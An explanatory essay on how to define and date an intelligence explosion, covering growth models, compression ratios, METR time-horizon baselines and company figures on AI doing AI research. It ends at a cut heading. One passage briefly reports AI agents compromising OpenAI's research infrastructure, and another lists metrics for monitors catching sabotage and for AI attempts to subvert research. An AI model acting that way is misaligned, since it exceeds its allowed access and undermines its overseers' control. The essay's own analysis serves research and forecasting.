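Ord names condition 1 after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. To meet it, generation times must shrink fast enough that their total is finite. Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the condition because they add up to 2, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their total eventually exceeds any number.

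Two of Ord's examples show that the theorem has odd consequences. In a multiplying process, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In an adding process, the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n. Suppose A starts at 1 in both. After four trips, or about 2.1 units of time, the multiplying process has reached a number with 620 digits, while the adding process has reached about 3.1. Yet only the adding process ever becomes infinite, after about 100 units of time. A definition of an explosion that required infinity would therefore include the adding process and exclude the multiplying one, which is surely not what anyone wants the word to mean.

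### Solomonoff's four years

The speed explosion that Solomonoff described in 1985 is the classic example of a shrinking loop. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years until AI researchers that run on them take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes half a year:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

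After four years, computing speed is infinite. Both of Ord's conditions hold, because the times add up to a finite total and the speed doubles on every trip.

In practice, the idea in this example fails because the tenth doubling would have to take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes, including the time to design, manufacture and install the chips. If no doubling could take less than three months, the doubling time would stop shrinking after 3.75 years. Speed would then double four times a year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

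In a fuller version that Sandberg describes, the date depends on how much people spend on AI. If computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years at one level of spending, 11 years at a tenth of that level and more than 21 years at a hundredth.

Software might allow much shorter loops than chips do. Forethought suggests that AI could keep finding ways to speed up training, so each new model would take less time to produce. Ord agrees but expects this time to reach a floor. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it, but he thinks such narrow improvements would soon run out unless the model itself also got better. In Li and colleagues' models, any fixed delay before an improvement comes into use also rules out reaching infinity in a finite time.

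If the generation time has a minimum, an intelligence explosion would have several phases. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability levels off. Ord considers this sequence quite plausible. If he is right, then under a definition that requires acceleration throughout, the explosion would end just when growth was fastest. It would be better to require acceleration only at the start and to treat the explosion as lasting for as long as the growth rate stays far above its old level.

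### Acceleration with chips and researchers fixed

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps raising its own growth rate, with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. Adding more of either could otherwise speed up progress without any feedback from AI. To qualify, every further 1 percent rise in the level of technology must eventually raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, however advanced the technology already is. This excludes temporary spurts and jumps to a higher but constant rate.

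*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar test, which it calls the self-sustaining acceleration condition. For Chan and colleagues, a software-driven explosion requires both such acceleration and AI that compresses years of progress into months or less.

Tadepalli mainly changes how earlier models treat research labor. Those models measure it in a single unit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and instead divides research into tasks that all have to be done. He also separates two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets from a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do.

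An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. With 90 percent of tasks automated and Tadepalli's baseline settings, even unlimited computing power could raise research output to only about 370 times what the people could produce alone. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips supply the same amount of AI labor, spread across more tasks.

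Tadepalli turns this into two numbers, both of which must be above 1. One of them, the efficiency returns, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. He estimates that efficiency has been growing by about 150 percent a year and research staff by about 136 percent, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

The capability returns measure how quickly the bottleneck from human-only tasks eases. Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates them from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before, and he attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth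 to software. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45.

Both estimates are very uncertain. For the efficiency returns, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. For the capability returns, it runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli therefore ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
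| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. The model also leaves out the need for computing power in training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

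The definition sets no minimum speed. At the baseline estimate of returns, 1.07, a 1 percent increase in cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only 0.07 percent, so cumulative research would have to increase about 20,000-fold for the growth rate to double. That would still be an explosion by Tadepalli's definition, but growth with returns of 0.99, the median of the lower number in his simulations, would not. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between the two.

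### Why acceleration and infinity coincide in one model and not in another

In Tadepalli's model, technology sustains its acceleration under the same conditions that make it infinite in finite time, so he gets the same results with either definition. The conditions match because he requires every 1 percent rise in A to raise the growth rate by at least a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises at least as fast as some power of A, so A grows at least as fast as in the original equation with an exponent above 1.

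A log A fails his test, even though its growth rate never stops rising. The growth rate doubles when A goes from 10 to 100, but rises by only 10 percent when A goes from 10 billion to 100 billion, which is also a tenfold increase. A definition that requires only a rising growth rate would include A log A, so "sustained acceleration" needs a more precise definition.

In Ord's stepped version of the squared rule, growth accelerates as strongly as in the continuous version, but A never becomes infinite if each trip round the loop takes a fixed time. The growth rate per trip is proportional to A, so a 1 percent rise in A raises the rate by 1 percent. Tadepalli's model reaches infinity only because it leaves out generation time.

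### Feedback that runs through the economy

Tadepalli's definition holds the supply of chips fixed, but a booming AI industry would buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes faster than exponential if these two feedback effects together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

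A simplified example shows why the combination matters. Suppose each doubling in software technology leads, through better research, to 0.8 of a further doubling in software and 0.3 of a doubling in chips. Each doubling in chips likewise leads to 0.8 of a further doubling in chips and 0.3 of a doubling in software. Neither sector can sustain its own growth alone, since 0.8 is less than 1. But if both double at once, each then gains another 1.1 doublings, and the gains get larger with every round.

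In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5 percent of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that tasks which are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The simulation is a reason to take the other sectors seriously, but its six-year estimate has the same weakness as Solomonoff's four-year one, because both measure the time to a point that the real economy can't reach.

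Similarly, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that when improvements spread between organizations, AI research as a whole can amplify itself even though no single organization's research does. The same facts could therefore count as an explosion in the economy but not in software, or in the AI industry but not at any one company.

### Why modelers don't believe their own infinities

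Researchers generally treat an infinity as the point at which a model has stopped describing the world. Chan and colleagues argue that infinite labor could not produce infinite progress, because some problems have to be solved one after another and hardware can run only so fast. Sandberg compares growth models with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which also produce infinities. Physicists take these as signs of where the theories no longer apply, not as reasons to discard them. An infinity in a growth model probably means that growth will change character before the predicted date, or that something the model leaves out will become important.

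Some economists, cited by Sandberg, reject any equation for the growth of knowledge that leads to infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg replies that a highly simplified model doesn't need to hold forever to be accurate for a while. His reply is convincing, partly because requiring a model to hold forever would also exclude exponential growth, which describes many things well for long periods. Even if a civilization spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, so its use of resources couldn't grow exponentially forever.

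Infinity as a criterion also has the advantage of depending less on the choice of scale, which helps because there is little agreement on how to measure intelligence. Taking a logarithm can change the shape of a curve, as it does with chess ratings. But if A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

The advantage disappears when a measure can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time between failures. A system that fails on one task in 1,000 goes about 1,000 tasks between failures. If it stops failing altogether, the average becomes infinite, although the success rate has only risen from 99.9 to 100 percent. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of task that METR tests, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples.

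### Population and 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over almost two thousand years. The curve has an asymptote at Friday, 13 November 2026, where the population becomes infinite. The forecast date has now arrived. Willms expresses their model in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* as an equation in which population growth depends on population raised to a power of about 2. This is the A² equation with population in place of capability.

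Their reasoning also resembled an argument about AI. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), von Foerster and his students thought that people's ability to communicate and cooperate could let population grow faster than exponentially, because a larger population would be better at overcoming the limits that hold back other species. The exact day was less serious, since it was von Foerster's birthday (Briefly News, *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction*, 2026) and the fit had a margin of error of about five and a half years either way.

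The day passed without incident, and there were a little over 8 billion people in the world. The curve had failed much earlier, but sources disagree about when. Sandberg puts the failure at about 1970. Willms finds that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, and IBTimes UK says that growth began to fall behind in about 1993. They are probably describing different things, because the percentage growth rate fell behind the curve before the number of people did. The rate peaked in the late 1960s and then fell, while the curve required it to keep rising, to about 3 percent a year by 1994. But population was ahead of the curve at the peak, so it took another two decades or so to fall behind. By 2020 the curve gave more than 25 billion people, over three times the real number.

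This history is a good test of the possible definitions. Someone watching the growth rate could have seen by the 1970s that the acceleration was over, while someone watching only the size of the population might have believed in the curve until the 1990s. Anyone waiting for the asymptote, which the population was never going to reach, would have waited until November 2026.

### A date that belongs to the equation

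The date of an asymptote is a property of the equation, but it makes a process look like an event. "Infinite in 2028", for example, sounds like a claim about something that will happen in 2028. If capability follows the curve for a while, it has to leave the curve before that date. People would experience the period of acceleration, followed by whatever ends it.

Even within a model, the date can be uncertain. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, more and more often as capability rises. The condition for reaching infinity stays the same, but the single date becomes a range of possible dates. If each improvement doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average, combining their formulas with Chan and colleagues' estimates gives an average date 19 months away, with a standard deviation of about seven months. The standard deviation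 shrinks only in proportion to the expected wait, so when that wait is down to two months, the standard deviation is still more than a third of it.

Sustained acceleration is a change with no built-in completion date. If a forecaster extends an accelerating curve to an asymptote in 2028, the curve must fail by then at the latest. How far capability gets depends on when the growth rate stops rising. Population's growth rate stopped rising more than 50 years before the asymptote.

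## Choosing a speed, a baseline and a time window

Many definitions of an intelligence explosion specify a speed but not the shape of the growth curve. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, describes an explosion in which "years of AI progress are compressed into months or less." A year of progress here means the amount AI made in a typical earlier year. Dividing the amount of progress by the time it took gives a compression ratio. Three years of progress in one calendar year is a ratio of 3, and so is one year of progress in four months.

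The wording covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in 11 months is a ratio of about 2.2, and five years in one month is a ratio of 60. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports a scenario from the same paper in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. If it took four weeks, the ratio would be 13. Read literally, the wording excludes this scenario because it involves only one year of progress rather than "years", even though it is about six times as fast as two years in 11 months.

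Davidson and Houlden, whose 2025 model Forethought cites, give numbers for both sides of the ratio. They start with AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, and they hold the company's computing power fixed. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that better software then brings at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it brings at least ten. Both figures assume that such AI already exists and that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review. A year of progress in this model includes the usual gains from both software and new chips. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years of its usual progress in one year to reach the three-year threshold.

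Other writers use different units. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes vast improvement over months to years. Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses world economic output, and some economists call growth in that output explosive when it reaches 30 percent a year.

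| Definition | What it measures | Speed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI progress | Years of progress in months or less | Earlier AI progress |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI progress from software, with chips fixed | 3 or 10 years of progress in one year | Recent progress from chips and software together |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI capabilities, improving mainly through software | Vast improvement in months to years | None |
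| Bostrom | The passage from human-level AI to superintelligence | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries | None |
| Christiano | World output | Slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | None |
| Explosive growth | World output | 30 percent a year | None |

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time between two levels of ability, so his categories need no baseline. But they need a date when AI reached the human level, and there is no obvious date if AI beats most people at mathematics but trails them at open-ended research. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a more specific point, an AI system that can do the job of the best human coder faster and cheaply. Their median forecast for the time from there to superintelligence is about a year. Few readers of AI 2027 would call a takeoff of that length moderate, but it falls in Bostrom's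 moderate category.

The economic tests are easier to compare when they are all expressed as growth rates. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, and one that grows by 30 percent a year doubles in 2.6 years. An economy has to grow by an average of 19 percent a year to double in four years.

Christiano's test depends on the order in which two doublings happen. Suppose world output grows by 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent in four successive years and by 100 percent in the fifth. Output has already grown about 2.6-fold, more than doubling, before the fifth year, so the takeoff is slow. If growth in the first four years is instead 3, 3, 10 and 30 percent, output grows only about 1.5-fold before the fifth year, and the takeoff is fast. People in the second case would have had one year of explosive growth, the year of 30 percent, as a warning.

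Neither economic test distinguishes between causes of growth. Guyana's economy grew by more than 30 percent in 2022 because the country had begun to pump oil. Such cases are one reason to apply the threshold to the whole world rather than to single countries. The tests could also miss an explosion confined to one company's software for a year or two.

### Whether an arbitrary cut-off is a defect

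Forethought calls any exact speed for an intelligence explosion "fairly arbitrary" and sets none. It would count a single large increase in the pace of progress from AI replacing human researchers, even with no further acceleration. Its separate paper on software explosions does require acceleration, so Forethought uses the term in two ways.

Arbitrary cut-offs are common and often harmless. Meteorologists call an Atlantic tropical storm a hurricane when its sustained winds reach 74 miles per hour. The category works because forecasters agreed on the number in advance and measure wind the same way.

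The choice of cut-off matters less the faster the speed itself is changing, so it matters least for the abrupt change that most people associate with the word "explosion." Suppose one person sets the cut-off at a compression ratio of 3 and another at 10. If the ratio doubles every six months, they will date the explosion about ten months apart. If it rises by only 10 percent a year, their dates will be more than 12 years apart.

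The choice of cut-off matters much more for probabilities. Davidson and Houlden's model gives 60 percent for a ratio of 3 and 20 percent for a ratio of 10, so two people who accept all its assumptions but use different cut-offs could disagree about whether an explosion is likely. Forethought's paper on the three types of explosion doesn't need a cut-off because its percentages are for acceleration, which it defines. Anyone who gives a probability for "an intelligence explosion" needs to state a cut-off, even an arbitrary one.

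### Three years in one, measured by time horizon

For example, METR (2026) reports that its time-horizon measure doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, the horizon doubles about 5.1 times in three years (36 ÷ 7). To fit those doublings into one year, it would have to double every 2.3 months, a third of the baseline doubling time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. Measured against a baseline of 7 months, that is a speed-up of 1.9, just short of two years of progress in one. Using 3.6 months as the baseline instead makes the test much harder to pass. Three years then contain ten doublings, and fitting those into one year requires a doubling every 1.2 months.

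The seven-month figure is also uncertain. METR's more exact estimate is 196 days (6.4 months), which lowers the speed-up to 1.8. METR also fitted the trend from later starting points, using both its original set of 170 tasks and a revised set of 228. The table compares these baselines with the 3.6-month doubling time.

| Baseline | Doubling time | Speed-up at 3.6 months | Doubling time needed for three years in one |
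|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, rounded | 7 months | 1.9 | 2.3 months |
| 2019 to 2025, exact | 6.4 months | 1.8 | 2.1 months |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 5.4 months | 1.5 | 1.8 months |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 4.3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 months |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 3.6 months | 1.0 | 1.2 months |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 2.9 months | 0.8 | 1.0 month |

Depending on the row, the speed of AI progress has nearly doubled, stayed the same or fallen. All of these baselines are reasonable. The longest includes the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3, when horizons grew more slowly, and the shortest leave out everything before 2024. Even the closest comparison is between different tests, because Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks. The calculation also treats every doubling as the same amount of progress, whether the horizon grows from one minute to two minutes or from one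 week to two weeks.

The choice of measure can change the answer as much as the choice of baseline. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It found none in a fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for that test, too little for a reliable baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. The comparison covers only four months at one company, but it is a good reason to state the measure along with the speed.

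### Baselines that move

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate has a different baseline from the 1.9 based on time horizons, so the matching figures do not confirm each other.

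METR's main conclusion compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Time horizons were already doubling every three to four months over roughly that period, so they show little or no speed-up against a similar baseline. One possible explanation is that METR's assessment included models that Anthropic had not released, while the horizon figures cover public ones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 before METR added data from the unreleased models. It also reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more remarkable than it is.

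A baseline that keeps moving can hide an explosion completely. Suppose every year brings twice as much progress as the year before. Someone who always compares a year with the previous one gets a ratio of 2 every time and never sees three years of progress in one. Yet the fifth year after the starting year brings as much progress as 32 years at the starting year's pace. Journalists and companies can easily make this kind of comparison, because last year's pace is the one people remember.

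Forecasters have to choose a baseline too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR revisits a prediction of the longest time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but recent growth might have been faster, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours. About a month later, the estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already around 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally but concluded that the forecast had been too low.

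Kokotajlo and Lifland's "AI R&D progress multiplier" compares the progress a company makes using AI with the progress it would make at the same time without it. If the multiplier is 5, the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. Unlike a historical baseline, this comparison isolates what AI contributes. But nobody can observe the company working without AI, and estimates of how it would do become less reliable as its staff forget how they used to work.

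The multiplier can also rise without progress getting faster. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that people alone would now make progress at half their old pace, and AI doubles that pace. The multiplier is 2, but the company is progressing as fast as it used to.

Mixing the two kinds of baseline can exaggerate differences in speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers with fixed hardware would need for the three steps from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Their medians are about 4, 19 and 95 years, or nearly 120 years of work in roughly one year. This is not necessarily 12 times as fast as Davidson and Houlden's ten years of progress in one, because the 120 years are of increasingly slow progress by people who get no new chips, while the ten are at the fast pace of the early 2020s. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20 percent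 chance of an explosion faster than the AI 2027 median and about the same chance of ten years in one, so the two figures may describe similar speeds.

The safest baseline for a definition is a historical one with fixed dates. Anyone can see which period it covers and recalculate with another if that period turns out to be unrepresentative.

### Bursts in a short window

A short burst of progress can pass a speed test that the following year would fail. An analysis titled *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks at the gap between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which the company announced two months later. Converted from a benchmark index into time horizons, the gap is about 2.86 doublings. Measured against the seven-month baseline, that is 20 months of progress in two months, a compression ratio of 10. (The title's figure of eight months presumably reflects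 a faster and more recent baseline.)

If progress had then gone back to its old pace, the ratio would have fallen as the window got longer:

| Window | Progress at the baseline pace | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 months | 10 |
| 12 months | 30 months | 2.5 |
| 24 months | 42 months | 1.75 |

The same jump would pass a test of "three years in one" if someone annualized the first two months, but fail if they measured it over a full year.

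The size of this jump is also doubtful. It implies a horizon of about 87 hours for Mythos Preview, and Naam argues that such conversions greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. About seven months later, Kinniment and colleagues measured at most 27 hours for public models on their harder tasks.

Soon after Mythos was announced, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. A company that makes such an increase may be unable to repeat it the next year.

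METR's later data suggest that the speed-up was more than a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. This is one reader's fit to a small number of points, so it doesn't replace METR's estimate of 1.9. But if it is right, part of the apparent speed-up was a single gain, and only the 1.63 figure helps predict how fast progress will be next year.

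Measurement error makes short windows even less reliable. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) discusses a model whose estimated horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. A trend fitted through many models is much steadier than any single estimate, so a window should be long enough to include several major releases. At the 2026 pace of releases, that probably means at least six months.

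A longer window could miss a fast explosion that begins and ends inside it. Davidson and Houlden give about a 40 percent chance of three years of progress within four months, but only a 20 percent chance of ten years within twelve. The speeds are nearly the same, 9 and 10 years of progress per year, so a definition that requires a full year would apparently exclude about half of the cases that reach such a speed for a few months. Reporting both windows, as Davidson and Houlden do, is reasonable.

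### Speed that comes from chips or money

A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. Davidson and Houlden assume that computing power and software each account for half of recent progress. On that assumption, if a company's computing power starts to double five times as often while its software keeps improving at the old rate, it makes three years of progress in one (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3). It then passes the speed test even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

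According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If that estimate is right, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years of progress per year, and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. This is further from "two years in one" than the overall figure of 1.9.

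Outsiders can't check the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, although these factors can't explain why it lasted.

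Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. METR's findings strongly changed his view of when AI research will be fully automated, which he now thinks will probably happen sooner. They raised his estimate of the likelihood of an explosion after that point only moderately, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back later on.

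His distinction helps in interpreting any compression ratio. The ratio describes how fast a company is moving with all the chips, staff and money it has. It doesn't show whether AI's own contribution would keep growing if the supply of chips stopped growing, even if the company makes two years of progress each year for several years.

Whether extra chips should count depends on which feedback loop the definition includes. In a full-stack explosion, chips from factories that AI and robots built count, but not chips bought with investors' money. Chips bought with revenue from AI products fall in between, since AI helped to pay for them but did not make them. Definitions of a software explosion hold chips fixed, but nobody is likely to do so in practice, so an observer has to estimate how much progress better software alone would have produced.

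### How a threshold produces a date

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment but finds it highly useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. A speed threshold can provide such a point if people first agree on the measure of progress, the baseline dates, the required ratio to that baseline, the length of the time window and which causes count. The explosion then begins, by definition, on the first day when the window contains enough progress. Until they agree on all five, people with the same data can give different dates.

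Suppose progress jumps to four times its baseline pace on January 1, 2027, and stays there. The test is whether the previous 12 months contain three years of progress. On January 2 they contain slightly more than one year of progress, because nearly all of the window lies in 2026. The total reaches three years on September 1. If the test is instead one year of progress in four months, which is the same ratio, it is met in late March.

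The lag comes from excluding bursts. Once the test has been passed, a definition should date the explosion from the end of the window rather than the start, because the speed-up had certainly started by the end. Dating from the start would reduce the lag, but in this example the first test would then put the beginning at September 1, 2026, four months before anything changed.

Because measurements of speed are uncertain, the date when progress crosses a threshold can only be estimated as a range. Anthropic has set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one year. METR's estimate for October 2026 was about twice the earlier pace, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Anthropic would have been well past its threshold by October at 3 times the earlier pace, but still far below it at 1.3 times. Later measurements could narrow the range, provided that Anthropic and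 METR keep the same index and baseline.

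## Judging whether an intelligence explosion has begun

In February 2025 Elon Musk, who then ran the AI company xAI, wrote on X that we are "on the event horizon of the singularity." Four months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further, writing in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Neither man defined his terms, so whether they were right depends on what they meant.

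Nothing can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, so Altman's metaphor can be read as a claim that nobody could turn back any more. Events in 2026 count against that claim. In July, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The milder claim that stopping one project doesn't stop the work is easier to defend. In August, OpenAI restricted its new model, Astra, to more secure systems, and the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

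Yudkowsky used "event horizon" for a limit on prediction. Forecasts about AI have been poor, but this doesn't show that we have reached such a limit, because people can still make forecasts and learn from their errors. For example, thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. By that estimate, his forecast was too low by a third or more.

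Altman's other claim, that the takeoff has started, is easier to defend. In the same essay he called the use of AI tools by AI researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement." If any such use counts as the start, he was right, but under that definition a takeoff doesn't require progress to speed up.

OpenAI and Anthropic made more cautious statements in 2026, although the evidence had become stronger. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern," a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI still hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic's Sam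 McCandlish, who wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

These statements combine up to four claims: that AI takes part in AI research, that progress has sped up, that AI caused the speed-up, and that the speed-up will sustain itself. The evidence for each claim is weaker than the evidence for the one before it.

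### Whether AI takes part in the research

AI clearly takes part in AI research. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But code is only one part of research, and a lot of code can contain few useful ideas.

According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 26 percent of research work, including work other than coding, with only high-level human supervision in August 2026. Five months earlier, the share was 1 percent. That is a very fast rise, but it doesn't measure results. Suppose people do 100 units of work, and Claude adds 35 units of minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Claude's share is then 26 percent (35 ÷ 135), although people do as much as before and progress may hardly change.

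OpenAI measures running time instead. In mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, whereas before June they ran for less time than people worked. Agents therefore supplied about 76 percent of the combined hours (3.1 ÷ 4.1). This doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, whose figure is 26 percent, because an agent can run all night on a task that a person designed, or spend hours on a failed approach. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

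Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. In another experiment, agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two people working for a week closed 23 percent. The agents used 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week, but the computing cost only about $18,000.

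Companies choose which of these figures to publish and how to define them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Four concern oversight: tests of whether monitors catch sabotage, tests for misaligned behavior, defects in AI-generated work, and real attempts by AI to subvert research. The other ten help show how far automation has gone or how fast AI is improving.

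| Metric | What it can show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | The result depends on the people's skill |
| Computing power needed for a fixed result | How fast efficiency improves | It does not identify the cause |
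| Staff surveys | How useful researchers find AI | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences research strategy | Staff may understate it |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people now mostly direct and review AI | Time also shifts when priorities change |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI replaces people | Companies may hire more people until automation is complete |
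| Distribution of computing power | Whether more of it runs AI workers | Each task may simply use more computing |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines replace labor | It also rises when chips cost more |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much autonomy AI has | AI may not use its permissions |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, since one can make up for another's weakness. For example, if efficiency improved faster as researchers moved from writing code to reviewing AI's work, that would be better evidence than either change alone. None of the 14 metrics directly measures whether an acceleration would continue by itself. Computing efficiency comes closest, but an analyst would also need to know how much research effort each improvement took.

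### Whether progress has become faster

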